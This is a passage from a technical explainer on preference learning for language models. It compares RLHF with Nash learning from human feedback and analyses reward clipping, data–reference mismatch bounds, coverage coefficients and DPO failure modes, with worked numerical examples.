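LMArena already applies a correction of this general kind. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it weights battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear, partly because it cannot collect new votes on retired models. Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data, so outsiders can test how much a different weighting would change the rankings.

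It is uncertain how much pairing harms the real leaderboard, but some evidence suggests that one departure from the Bradley–Terry model has little effect on the order. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the fitted scores predict. Correcting for similarity between related models improved predictions of new votes but barely changed the ranking. They did not test the effect of pairing models differently, and votes alone are not enough to tell whether the ranking follows average utility.

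In some categories, too few votes may be a bigger problem than the choice of pairs. Sargent and colleagues report that in an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard, the data were compatible with any rank from 1 to 29 for the first-place model.

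## Bounds on the mismatch between preference data and reference policy

Gölz and colleagues left open how much RLHF can lose when the preference data come from the reference policy. At ICML 2026, Oko and colleagues showed that RLHF with clipped rewards has distortion of order β in this case, where μ = π_ref. They measure any mismatch between μ and π_ref by B, an upper bound on the log density ratio between the two distributions, and show that the distortion is Θ̃(β·B) in what they call a representative regime of KL regularisation.

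The symbol Θ̃ means that the upper and lower bounds match, apart from constant factors and logarithmic terms. In that regime, doubling B therefore roughly doubles the worst-case loss, and a better proof could not remove the dependence on B.

### When judges see the reference policy's own responses

The matched result that Brodkey and colleagues describe assumes that both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the reference policy, that the number of comparisons is unlimited, and that β is at least 1. Users then get at least a constant times 1/β of the best average utility within the KL limit. The unavoidable loss with one comparison per user, K, is close to β/2 for large β, so clipped RLHF is within a constant factor of the best possible. Its exact factor may still be worse than K, which NLHF achieves.

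The inequality behind the K² ceiling helps explain why it matters that μ matches π_ref. Suppose training chose the policy π with the highest average Borda score within the KL limit. If μ = π_ref, the reference policy has a Borda score of one half, because its samples are compared with other samples from the same policy. The reference policy also satisfies any KL limit, so π must score at least one half. The inequality then gives U(π_ref) ≤ K·U(π), and comparing π with the best policy π* gives U(π*) ≤ K²·U(π), the same bound as without a KL limit.

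This argument fails when the preference data and the reference policy are mismatched, because the reference policy can then score far below one half. In the three-response example, where judges mostly saw a response that the reference policy hardly ever gave, the reference policy scored about 0.076. Doing at least as well as the reference policy is therefore a very weak guarantee for π.

However, RLHF maximises the fitted reward, not the Borda score. The two rank responses in the same order but space them differently. The bound of order β for clipped rewards is also stronger than K², which grows like β²/4.

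### Why the size of a reward matters

Under a KL limit, the policy usually mixes several responses, and the mixture depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) write in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* that reward modelling is more than a prediction problem, because training exponentiates the learned reward to obtain the policy.

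This can hurt users even when μ = π_ref. For example, suppose β = 10 and the reference policy nearly always gives an ordinary response that everyone values at 0. It gives z once in a thousand times and x once in a billion times. Half of users value z at 1 and the rest value it at 0, while everyone values x at 1. With unlimited comparisons, the fitted rewards relative to the ordinary response are about 1.1 for z and 8.1 for x. The reward of x is therefore more than seven times that of z, although the average utility of x is only twice as high.

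Under a KL limit of 0.5, RLHF spends most of the allowed divergence on x:

| | Probability of z | Probability of x | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, rewards not clipped | 1.0% | 3.0% | 0.035 |
| RLHF, rewards clipped at 2 | 12.7% | almost 0 | 0.064 |
| Best policy within the limit | 12.7% | almost 0 | 0.064 |

Making a one-in-a-billion response common requires a large divergence from the reference policy, and z offers users a better trade-off. The unclipped reward exaggerates the advantage of x because a response that wins almost every comparison gets very large log-odds. Capping the reward at 2 removes most of this exaggeration.

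A ceiling can also discard real information. Suppose instead that all users agree, valuing one response at 0.2 and another at 1. The correct rewards at β = 10 are 2 and 10, and a ceiling of 2 makes them equal. If the reference policy strongly favours the worse response, the trained policy will too, and users can lose a factor of almost 5 in value. Unclipped RLHF would have no loss, because a single set of scores describes everyone. The loss from clipping is still within order β, as the theorem allows, but it shows that clipping at an arbitrary point can make results worse.

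Clipping rewards from below can reduce the loss in the exponential construction. In the earlier example, the reward model wrongly ranked b slightly above a, with both about three units below c. A floor two units below c would give a and b the same reward. Since the policy cannot reach c, training would then leave a and b at 50% each, for an average utility of 0.12. Unclipped RLHF moves to b and gets 0.05. The best possible value is 0.19, so clipping would reduce the loss from a factor of 3.8 to 1.6, even though the data are as mismatched as before.

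The β·B bound fails for unclipped RLHF at some KL limits. One example is the same construction with β = 20, a minority of about two users in 100 million, and judges who see c almost exclusively. If the reference policy gives c with probability e^(−750) and the KL limit is log 2, B is about 750 and β·B is about 15,000, but unclipped RLHF loses a factor of about a million. Constants and logarithmic terms cannot explain the difference, because the loss grows exponentially with β while B needs to grow only roughly as β². A floor on the reward reduces the loss in this example to about 2.

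Developers already clip rewards for other reasons. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) lists clipping and rescaling among the existing ways to stop a policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. Clipping also limits how far a penalised policy can move from the reference. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) shows that, at the optimum, the KL divergence is at most the gain in average reward divided by λ. If all rewards lie within a range of width 2 and λ is 0.1, the divergence is therefore at most 20 nats (the unit of divergence when logarithms are natural). A cut-off chosen for either purpose may not suit the distortion theorem.

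### What B measures

The density ratio of a response is its probability under one distribution divided by its probability under the other. B bounds the logarithm of this ratio over all responses, so a single response can make B large. B = 2.3 allows a tenfold difference in probability, and B = 6.9 allows a thousandfold difference.

The ratio can be μ/π_ref or π_ref/μ. The table shows the largest logarithm of each, with B large enough to bound both. Each triple gives the probabilities of responses a, b and c, rounded in the third and fourth rows.

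| μ | π_ref | Largest log(μ/π_ref) | Largest log(π_ref/μ) | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| (0.03, 0.03, 0.94) | (0.5, 0.5, 10⁻⁶) | 13.8 | 2.8 | 13.8 |
| (0.03, 0.03, 0.94) | (0.5, 0.5, 10⁻²⁰) | 46.0 | 2.8 | 46.0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.2 | infinite | infinite |

In the last row, judges never see a response that the model gives a fifth of the time, so no finite B exists. Gölz and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every response has positive probability under μ.

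The first row shows that β·B does not apply at every value of B. At B = 0 it would give a distortion of zero, but distortion is never below 1 for a shared policy. The matched case has a separate bound of order β, and β·B is informative only when B exceeds a constant.

A simple mixture policy shows why we can expect a linear dependence on B. The policy samples from μ with probability q and from π_ref otherwise. Its divergence from π_ref is at most q·B, so a KL limit of τ allows q = τ/B. When the responses that judges saw are much better than the model's usual ones, some policy within the limit can achieve at least τ/B of their average utility. Doubling B halves this guaranteed share. In the third row, with a limit of log 2, the share is about 5 percent. The lower bound of Oko and colleagues shows that clipped RLHF has this kind of dependence in the worst case.

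The loss also depends on the strength of the KL term, and Oko and colleagues give bounds for several regimes. When the KL limit is zero, every method must return the reference policy, so the loss is a factor of 1 however large B is. When the limit allows every policy, unclipped RLHF loses at most a factor of K², also regardless of B. Mismatch increases the loss between these extremes, where the policy can move away from the reference but cannot reach the best responses that judges saw.

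### How extreme a mismatch has to be

Together, the two papers' results suggest that if the distortion of clipped RLHF is of order β·B, it can grow exponentially with β only if B does too. In the direction of mismatch that matters for the three-response construction, this requires the reference policy to give almost zero probability to some response that judges often see.

Ignoring constants and logarithmic terms, β·B reaches e^β when B is e^β/β. At β = 10, this is about 2,200 nats, so a response that makes up most of what judges see would need a reference probability of about 10⁻⁹⁵⁷. At β = 4.6, where users make the wrong choice 1 percent of the time between responses worth 1 and 0, it is only about 22 nats, which corresponds to a reference probability of less than one in a billion. The contrast between linear and exponential growth is large for very consistent users but is not very informative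 at a β of 4 or 5.

In their summary for general readers, Oko and colleagues describe the loss under mismatch as "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme". Whether mismatches between language models are extreme depends heavily on what counts as a response.

The log ratio between two models for a response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) computes this sum for the policy that generated a batch of responses and the policy being trained, then exponentiates it to get a weight for each response. The same calculation applies to μ and π_ref. If they differ by an average of 0.1 nats per token in the same direction over a 300-token response, the response has a log ratio of 30. Its probability differs between the two models by a factor of about 10 trillion, and B must be at least 30.

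With β = 4.6, the product β·B is at least 138. Up to the missing constants, the bound then guarantees users at most about 1/138 of the best average utility. This factor of 138 is even larger than e^4.6, which is about 99. The actual loss can be much smaller. In the three-response example at β = 5, a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰ for c gives a β·B of about 230, but RLHF loses only a factor of 1.6, even without clipping. The loss approaches a factor of 3.8 only as that probability approaches zero.

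B may be large even when responses are sampled from the reference policy itself. Many developers generate text at a sampling temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens likelier (this temperature is unrelated to the choice sharpness β). Suppose a model assigns two tokens probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. At a sampling temperature of 0.7, the first probability rises to 0.96, a log ratio of 0.063. A response that takes the likelier token at 300 such points has a log ratio of about 19. If the developer also removes unlikely tokens during sampling, as some common methods do, the reference policy can produce responses that judges never see, and B is infinite.

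These numbers can exaggerate the problem because much of the difference between texts is in their wording. If every user values all wordings of an answer equally, those wordings get the same fitted reward and keep their reference odds relative to each other, so we can apply the theory to answers instead of individual texts. Suppose the model behind μ answers a question correctly 60 percent of the time and the reference model 50 percent of the time. B may exceed 30 for texts because the two models phrase their answers very differently, but it is only 0.22 for the two kinds of answer, right and wrong.

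On this reading, a moderate loss is plausible when the two models differ mainly in style, but less so when a small model learns from comparisons between answers it could never write. Real reward models also respond to length, tone and formatting, so grouping texts by their content does not remove all the mismatch. To learn much from B about a particular training run, a developer would have to decide which differences matter to users and estimate how often each model produces each kind of answer.

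### Dependent pairs, finite data and new prompts

B compares distributions over single responses, so it does not measure whether the pairs are well chosen. In the chain of narrow wins, where judges mainly compare neighbours, B is zero if π_ref equals the overall frequency of each response, but the loss of unclipped RLHF is still unbounded. The matched guarantee does not apply because it requires independent draws.

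Finite datasets create another difficulty. When μ = π_ref, a response that the model gives once in a billion attempts will almost never appear in a dataset of a million comparisons, yet the limiting reward is defined as if judges had compared it many times. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies limited numbers of comparisons when a single true reward exists. One of its constructions compares every pair in a chosen set of responses once, so a million comparisons are enough for a set of 1,414 responses. As the set grows, the expected gap in true reward between the response the method picks and the best one in the set shrinks to zero, even though the judgements are noisy. The result does not deal with disagreement among judges, and 1,414 texts are a tiny part of what a language model can write.

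Gölz and colleagues analyse each prompt separately, but a deployed model has to generalise from comparisons on some prompts to others. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates prompt shift from policy shift and gives prompt shift a coefficient that depends only on the two prompt distributions. Suppose a developer collects comparisons on cooking questions, with both responses sampled from the reference policy, and then trains the model on legal questions. B can be zero for every cooking question, but the reward model may still score legal answers inaccurately.

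## Whether the algorithm or the mismatch is the cause

Gölz and colleagues see the exponential loss as a limitation of RLHF's scalar reward. Oko and colleagues reply that it is not a fundamental property of the algorithm and attribute it to the mismatch between μ and π_ref. The papers share an author, Nika Haghtalab, and their theorems don't contradict each other. They reach different conclusions because Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF under mismatch with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which uses the same preference data without fitting a reward, while Oko and colleagues compare it with RLHF on matched data.

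### A game between two policies

In NLHF, two players each choose a policy within the KL limit. Each policy gives one response, and a random user picks the one they prefer. The first player's payoff is the margin, the chance of winning minus the chance of losing:

M(π, π′) = average of p(x beats y) − p(y beats x), with x drawn from π and y from π′.

The second player's payoff is −M. NLHF returns the policy whose margin against its toughest rival within the limit is as high as possible.

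That margin is zero. A mixture of two policies within the KL limit is also within it, and the margin is linear in each policy, so the game has a value v by von Neumann's minimax theorem. The first player can guarantee a margin of v, and the second can prevent anything higher. Both players choose from the same policies, and swapping them reverses the sign of the margin, so v = −v and v is zero. The NLHF policy therefore wins at least half the time against every policy within the limit.

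One of those rivals is π*, the policy with the highest average utility. By the lemma that traps win rates between two lines, a policy that wins at least half the time against π* loses at most a factor of

K = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

No method can avoid this loss with one comparison per user, so NLHF has the best possible guarantee. The guarantee holds for every μ and π_ref, because the reference only determines which policies the players may choose, and μ only affects how accurately the win rates can be estimated from the data. Gölz and colleagues point out that the proof uses KL divergence only to ensure that the set of permitted policies is closed and convex, so the bound also covers other limits, such as one on χ² divergence.

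Without a KL limit, NLHF is the same as maximal lotteries, a voting rule that Halpern and colleagues say Kreweras introduced and Fishburn developed. The rule always chooses a response that beats every other in a majority vote (a Condorcet winner) if there is one, and spreads probability over several responses if the majorities form a cycle instead.

Suppose a third of users rank three destinations as sea, mountains, city, another third as mountains, city, sea, and the rest as city, sea, mountains. The sea then beats the mountains, the mountains beat the city, and the city beats the sea, each by two to one. The maximal lottery suggests each destination a third of the time, regardless of which responses judges see. If half the responses judges see suggest the mountains and a quarter each suggest the sea and the city, the sea has a Borda score of 0.54, the mountains 0.50 and the city 0.46. RLHF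 then always suggests the sea, because it beats the mountains, which judges see most often. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also uses a majority cycle to show that RLHF's result depends on which comparisons are in the dataset.

NLHF's better worst case doesn't make it better for every population. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes five people choosing a colour. Two rank red, green, blue, and three rank blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the others by three votes to two, but Borda count, which adds up each person's pairwise preferences, chooses red by seven to six. The paper presents this as counterintuitive. But if everyone values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their third at 0, red has an average utility of 0.7 and blue 0.6. If judges saw the colours equally often, RLHF would serve this group better than NLHF, even with noisy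 choices at β = 5.

### NLHF in the three-response example

In the example where RLHF loses a factor of 3.8, the reference almost never gives c, so every policy within the limit is close to a mixture of a and b. Users pick a over b 69.5 percent of the time, a margin of 0.39. A policy that gives a with probability q therefore has a margin of 0.39·(q − q′) against one that gives it with probability q′. This margin is largest at q = 1, so NLHF always gives a, which is also best for users.

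The table shows the average utility when the reference gives c more often, with the same μ and a KL limit of log 2:

| Reference probability of c | RLHF | NLHF | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 1 in a million | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| approaching 0 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The choice of method hardly matters until c is very rare under the reference.

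In practice, developers would use a KL penalty instead of a limit. The first player's payoff is then

M(π, π′) − λ·KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ·KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

Against a fixed rival, this is the penalised RLHF objective with each response's margin over the rival as its reward, so the closed form from RLHF applies. At equilibrium, the rival is the policy itself:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(m(y)/λ) / Z, where m(y) is the margin of y against π.

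RLHF has the same formula, but its reward ranks responses by how they do against μ, while NLHF scores them against the trained policy's own responses. When the policy can't produce c and λ = 0.1, response a makes up 98 percent of NLHF's outputs but only 44 percent of RLHF's. However, λ isn't directly comparable between the two methods, because it multiplies a penalty on margins in one and a penalty on log-odds in the other.

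The guarantee also holds in the penalised game. If a rival with no more divergence than π had a positive margin against it, the rival's penalty would be no larger than π's, so the rival's total payoff would be positive. That is impossible against an equilibrium policy. π therefore wins at least half the time against every such rival, and the same proof bounds its loss by K relative to all policies at least as close to the reference.

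### Two comparisons, two verdicts

The case against the algorithm is that, with the same comparisons, reference policy and KL limit, RLHF can lose a factor that is exponential in β, while NLHF never loses more than K. Only the training method differs, so the extra loss must come from something RLHF does that NLHF does not. RLHF reduces all the win rates to one score per response, and fitting those scores gives up accuracy on pairs that judges rarely see.

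The argument that the mismatch is the cause rests on keeping the algorithm fixed and changing the data. If judges compare responses from the reference policy, RLHF with clipped rewards loses at most a factor of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant. With this data, RLHF gives *a* in the example, as NLHF does.

| | μ far from π_ref | μ = π_ref |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF's worst case | exponential in β | of order β, if rewards are clipped |
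| NLHF's worst case | K, about β/2 | at most K |

Both arguments are sound. The exponential loss occurs only when the scalar fit and the mismatch are both present, so removing either one prevents it. Neither argument shows that one condition is enough by itself, and the loss can't be meaningfully divided into a share caused by each.

By the same reasoning, the KL limit and the users' disagreement are also causes, since the loss disappears without them too. Developers want the limit and can't change the users, so they don't blame either. Whether they blame the algorithm or the data also depends on what they take as given. A developer who has bought a dataset written mostly by stronger models would treat the data as fixed and change the training method. A laboratory with an established RLHF pipeline and a budget for new comparisons would rather change the data. The answer also depends on what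 counts as RLHF. If the term means the standard pipeline, in which judges compare samples from the model about to be trained, the exponential construction is a misuse of RLHF. Gölz and colleagues treat μ as an input that the algorithm has to handle, so by their definition the construction shows a failure of RLHF.

The comparison favouring matched data is less well controlled than the one favouring NLHF because it also introduces clipping. In the three-response example, clipping alone reduces the loss from 3.8 to 1.6. Even when the data match, the algorithm causes a small part of the problem. Gölz and colleagues note that their lower bound for RLHF without a KL limit still applies when μ = π_ref. For large β, unclipped RLHF can therefore lose a factor of about β on matched data, twice NLHF's worst case.

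Distortion is harder to explain by mismatch when pairs are dependent. In the chain of narrow wins, unclipped RLHF's loss has no upper limit even when B = 0, while NLHF's is at most K as long as every pair has some chance of being compared. One could broaden "mismatch" to include which pairs judges compare, but B would no longer measure it.

### How much data NLHF needs

NLHF's guarantee is the same for every μ only when the number of comparisons is unlimited. In the example, a and b each make up 3 percent of what judges see, so judges compare them in 2·0.03·0.03 = 0.18 percent of draws. That pair decides which response NLHF gives. A dataset of 1,000 comparisons has fewer than two such pairs on average, and one in six such datasets has none. With 10,000 comparisons there are about 18, and a comes out ahead more than nine times in ten. RLHF does little better than chance with 10,000 comparisons,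 and with unlimited data it chooses b.

The main error term in Gölz and colleagues' bound for NLHF is proportional to 1/(p·√n) with one comparison per user, where n is the number of users and p is the probability of the rarest response under μ. Halving p therefore requires four times as many users for the same accuracy. Their bound for RLHF has an error term that depends on p in the same way, so NLHF isn't at a special disadvantage. But the cases where NLHF should help most are also those where it needs the most data. At β = 10, the construction that makes RLHF lose a factor of 500 requires a and b each to be rarer than one in 21,000. Judges would then compare them less than once in 220 million draws, so any realistic dataset would contain no direct evidence about the pair for NLHF to use either.

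A real system would use a preference model, a network that takes two responses and predicts which one users will prefer. For 1,000 responses to a prompt, a reward model has to learn 1,000 scores, while a preference model has to learn almost 500,000 win rates. The preference model can generalise from one pair to similar pairs, but the theory doesn't predict how well.

Finding the equilibrium is also harder than maximising a reward. Halpern and colleagues explain that a linear program solves the game when there are only a few candidate responses, but that language models need self-play, in which a policy trains against opponents drawn from its own earlier versions. Training against only the latest version can cycle. In the destination example, the best reply to always suggesting the sea is the city, the best reply to the city is the mountains, and the best reply to the mountains is the sea.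 Self-play methods have to average over past opponents or slow the updates to settle on the mixture. The guarantee applies to the equilibrium, so a training run that stops elsewhere may not have the guarantee.

NLHF doesn't fully solve the problem of near-duplicates either. Exact copies of a response have no effect on maximal lotteries, but Halpern and colleagues report that a near-copy can change the result however close it is to the original.

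### Keeping the data matched

The matched guarantee for RLHF requires only the reference policy to match μ, so the trained policy can move away from μ. The reference stops matching when a developer makes the trained policy the reference for a second round but keeps the old comparisons. At the optimum of the first round, log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y)/λ − log Z. If the rewards lie within a range of width 2 and λ = 0.1, this log ratio can be as large as 20 in either direction, so B can rise from 0 to 20 in one round. Adding an equal number of new comparisons doesn't help much, because pooling at most halves how often judges see any old response, which lowers its log ratio by no more than log 2, or about 0.7.

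This kind of mismatch may be less harmful than its size suggests. In the proof of RLHF's K² ceiling, an intermediate step gives

U(y*) ≤ K·U(w) + (K − 1)·U(μ),

where w now stands for the response with the highest Borda score among those the policy can reach, and y* for the best of them. If the responses that judges saw are no better on average than w, the loss is at most 2K − 1, or about 4.1 at β = 5. Comparisons from earlier, weaker versions of a model are of this kind. The bound becomes useless when judges saw much better responses than the policy can give. In the three-response example, U(μ) is 0.90 and b is worth only 0.05. Using a stronger model's answers to train a weaker one is therefore the more dangerous case. This argument considers only the order of the rewards, however, and under a KL limit their sizes matter too.

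Collecting new comparisons in every round restores the match, but the developer still has to draw both responses in each pair independently, instead of pairing each new response with an old one.

### Changing only the fit

A developer can also change only how the reward model learns from the comparisons, while keeping the data and the policy training the same. One example is the sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues, which counts how often the scores match users' choices and ignores the size of the score gaps.

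The proof that it ranks responses correctly under symmetry splits a user's utility gap between any two responses into the average gap and a personal deviation. Symmetry makes deviations of d and −d equally common. If the average gap is zero, each response wins exactly half the time, because σ(d) + σ(−d) = 1. Raising the average gap raises every user's chance of choosing the first response, so that response wins more than half its comparisons exactly when its average utility is higher. This holds for any way of choosing pairs, including dependent ones.

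In the three-response example, most choices favour c over a, c over b, and a over b. The sign estimator therefore ranks them c, a, b under any μ that includes all three. With this reward, RLHF under the KL limit would give a. This narrows the criticism of the algorithm to the logistic fit. A scalar reward with the correct order exists, but the logistic fit doesn't find it because it gives up accuracy on the pair a–b to gain accuracy on pairs that include c.

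The 95/5 population isn't symmetric, though, so the correct result isn't guaranteed. In the population that gives the lower bound K, where a few users care a great deal about one response, the sign estimator ranks that response last if it narrowly loses each comparison. When majorities form a cycle, no ranking agrees with all of them, and which majority the estimator overrules depends on how often judges see each pair. In the chain of narrow wins, where judges mostly compare neighbours, the estimator ranks the worst response first, just as RLHF does. NLHF handles both the cycle and the chain, so keeping a scalar reward has a disadvantage.

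Knowing the order of the responses also isn't enough to set the odds between them under a KL penalty. For utilities that are linear in a response's features, Aouad and colleagues show that the estimator recovers the direction of the average weights. Only the overall scale is unknown, and a developer can adjust λ to compensate. The error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3) for n comparisons, so halving it takes eight times the data. With the best earlier estimators for equally general populations, the error shrinks like n^(−1/d) for d features, which is far too slow for the thousands of features in a language model.

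In their simulation, which did not assume symmetry, the angle between the fitted and the true average weights fell from 63 degrees under the ordinary fit to 41 degrees. Even at 63 degrees, the ordinary fit differed from the population's average preferences on only 12 percent of comparisons.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, propose another change to the fit. They train on majority labels, which ranks responses by Copeland's rule. In the example, a's Borda score becomes 0.045 and b's becomes 0.015, so a ranks higher. This method requires several labels per pair to identify the majority. It also makes the sizes of the rewards arbitrary. If the majority labels contain no cycle, widening the score gaps always improves the logistic fit, so the gaps depend on when training stops or on an added penalty.

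### Whether worst cases describe practice

Xiao and colleagues mainly aim to explain why RLHF works well although it violates so many standards from voting theory. They argue that the violations depend on data that developers rarely have. In most datasets, at most one person labels each pair, so a response's recorded win rate against another is either 0 or 1. They prove that RLHF then ranks a Condorcet winner first if the labels contain one. When every pair has one label, this follows because a response that wins all its comparisons also has the most wins.

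This doesn't settle the question of distortion, because a winner in the labels may not be a winner among users. Suppose 60 percent of users prefer one response to each of ten others. If a different user labels each pair, that response wins all ten comparisons only 0.6 percent of the time. A Condorcet winner may also have a lower average utility than another response, as blue does in the colour example.

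In the exponential construction, the KL limit keeps the policy from reaching c, so the order of a and b, which rank lower, also matters. A guarantee about first place doesn't cover that order. Xiao and colleagues have a result for the whole ranking, but it requires majority labels without cycles. When c stands for many equally good texts, the labels comparing those texts are random, so cycles are practically certain.

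Cycles may be common. Xiao and colleagues cite an analysis by Liu and colleagues (2025) in which the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows, even with only three labellers. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites the same work for the result that this probability approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of labellers grows, and concludes that reward-based alignment is statistically fragile. But a cycle somewhere among the responses doesn't rule out a Condorcet winner, so cycles are a bigger problem for the result about the whole ranking than for the one about first place.

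The objection still holds against the exponential lower bound, which proves only that a bad case exists. Gölz and colleagues don't estimate how often real prompts come close to that case, and their example needs a large mismatch in a particular direction. The simulation by Aouad and colleagues suggests that the ordinary fit often correctly identifies which of two responses people prefer on average, but it doesn't measure the utility lost under a KL limit.

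The objection doesn't weaken the upper bounds for NLHF and for RLHF on matched data, because they hold for every population that fits the model, however rare. But they allow substantial losses. The theorem by Oko and colleagues guarantees matched RLHF only a share of the best possible utility proportional to 1/β, and at β = 4.6 no method can guarantee more than 43 percent of it from one comparison per user. Their summary for general readers claims more, saying that matched RLHF can produce a model "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model".

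## Coverage: where preference data can support a learned policy

Most distortion bounds assume unlimited comparisons. With a finite dataset, preference training can go wrong even if a single user makes all the choices. The reward model learns little about responses that judges rarely or never see, and training may make the policy give those responses more often. Coverage is how well the preference data represent the responses a policy gives.

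The mismatch bound B, by contrast, compares μ with π_ref and limits the loss from their disagreement when data are unlimited. Even when B is zero, a finite dataset may not include responses that the trained policy gives.

### Coverage coefficients

A coverage coefficient is the largest value of π(y)/μ(y) over all responses. A value of 100 means that a policy gives some response 100 times as often as judges see it. Theorems differ in which policies they include. Suppose μ and π_ref both give three responses with probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01:

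| Coefficient | Policies included | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Global | all | 100 |
| KL-ball | those within 0.5 nats of π_ref | 22 |
| KL-ball | those within 0.1 nats of π_ref | 8 |
| Single-policy | only the one that always gives the first response | 1.4 |

The global coefficient is always 1 divided by the smallest probability under μ, because one of the policies always gives the rarest response.

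Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the average ratio over the policy's own responses:

C(π) = Σ π(y)² / μ(y).

This version determines how much a reward error can grow when the policy changes. Let e be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward on responses drawn from μ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on responses drawn from π is at most √C(π) · e. If e is 0.1, the average error is at most 0.12 for a policy that always gives the first response, but it can reach 1 for a policy that always gives the third. It reaches 1 when the learned reward is exactly right on the two common responses and wrong by 1 on the rare one.

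The squared error e² shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, so the error on π's responses shrinks like √(C(π)/n). Reducing that error to ε therefore takes a number of comparisons proportional to C(π)/ε².

For language, the global coefficient is too large to be useful. A text of 300 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰, so the coefficient is at least 10⁹⁰. A single policy can still have good coverage. If the reference answers a question correctly half the time, a policy that keeps only the correct answers, in their original proportions, doubles the probability of each, so its coefficient is 2 even though every text is extremely rare.

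### Responses that DPO's loss ignores

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the log ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, so it constrains the odds between responses in the dataset but not their total probability.

Suppose a reference policy gives y₃ once in 10,000 attempts and splits the rest evenly between y₁ and y₂. A developer draws 1,000 comparisons from it, and y₃ happens not to appear in any of them. Users prefer y₁ to y₂ 73 percent of the time, so at λ = 1 the loss is lowest when y₁ is 2.7 times as likely as y₂. Both of these policies satisfy that condition:

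| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 50% | 0.01% | 0 |
| Policy A | 73% | 27% | 0.01% | 0.11 |
| Policy B | 7% | 3% | 90% | 8.0 |

DPO's loss is the same for both policies. Under policy B, even the preferred response has fallen from 50 to 7 percent, and the lost probability has gone to y₃, which no judge has evaluated. Policy B implies that y₃ has a reward about 11 higher than y₁, and no comparison contradicts this. Which policy training reaches depends on the network and the optimiser.

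*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO can fail in this way even when its implied rewards are nearly correct on the data. In the paper's example, the reference policy produces y₁ and y₂ but never y₃. Suppose the best policy produces y₁ and y₂ with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and DPO's implied rewards for both are too low by 0.1. At λ = 1, this multiplies each probability by e^(−0.1), or about 0.90. The two probabilities then add up to about 0.90, and the remaining 0.10 or so goes to y₃. Because the reference policy never produces y₃, the KL divergence is infinite and the penalised objective is minus infinity.

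If the reference probability is tiny rather than zero, the divergence is finite but can still be large, as policy B shows. The result also explains why the equivalence between DPO and RLHF can fail in practice. The equivalence requires the implied reward to be right for every response, but finite data can show only that it is right on average for responses like those in the dataset.

A fall in the probability of preferred responses isn't always a fault. Suppose the reward is linear in a feature that takes the values 0, 1 and 2 for y₁, y₂ and y₃, and judges compare only y₁ with y₂. If their choices imply that y₂'s reward is higher by 1, a linear model correctly infers that y₃ is better still. With λ = 0.5 and a uniform reference policy, the best policy gives y₃ 87 percent of the time. It gives y₂, the preferred response in the data, only 12 percent of the time, down from 33 percent under the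 reference.

In simulations, Song and colleagues first gave 100 responses 16 features each and generated 10,000 comparisons among 50 of them. DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model both raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely on average. They then removed the features, so that a comparison gave information only about the two responses compared. The data covered half of 500 responses. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, even though the data contained no information about their rewards.

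### Fresh samples without new labels

RLHF with a reward model estimates the KL penalty from the current policy's own responses. If the policy starts giving y₃, y₃ appears in the samples and the penalty rises. DPO lacks this safeguard because it never samples from its policy. Here, "online" training means drawing fresh responses, which doesn't require new human judgements.

Song and colleagues prove a guarantee for each method, assuming that judges compare responses from the reference policy and that one reward function explains all choices. If e is the root-mean-square error of the reward on the reference's responses, then the shortfall in the penalised objective is at most of order

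- C_global · e for DPO, where C_global is the global coefficient
- C_KL · e for RLHF, where C_KL is the coefficient for policies within 2R/λ nats of the reference, and learned rewards lie between −R and R.

The bound on rewards is essential because a reward model with no data on y₃ could otherwise give it an arbitrarily high score. Developers can enforce the bound by clipping or normalising rewards. DPO has no separate reward to clip, and its implied reward is unbounded.

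The KL-ball coefficient is never larger than the global one, but for very rare responses it isn't much smaller. If a response has a reference probability of e^(−100), a policy within 1 nat of the reference can still produce it about 1 percent of the time, so the KL-ball coefficient is only about 94 times smaller than the global coefficient of e¹⁰⁰. The closed-form optimum gives a more useful bound because it multiplies no response's probability by more than e^(2R/λ).

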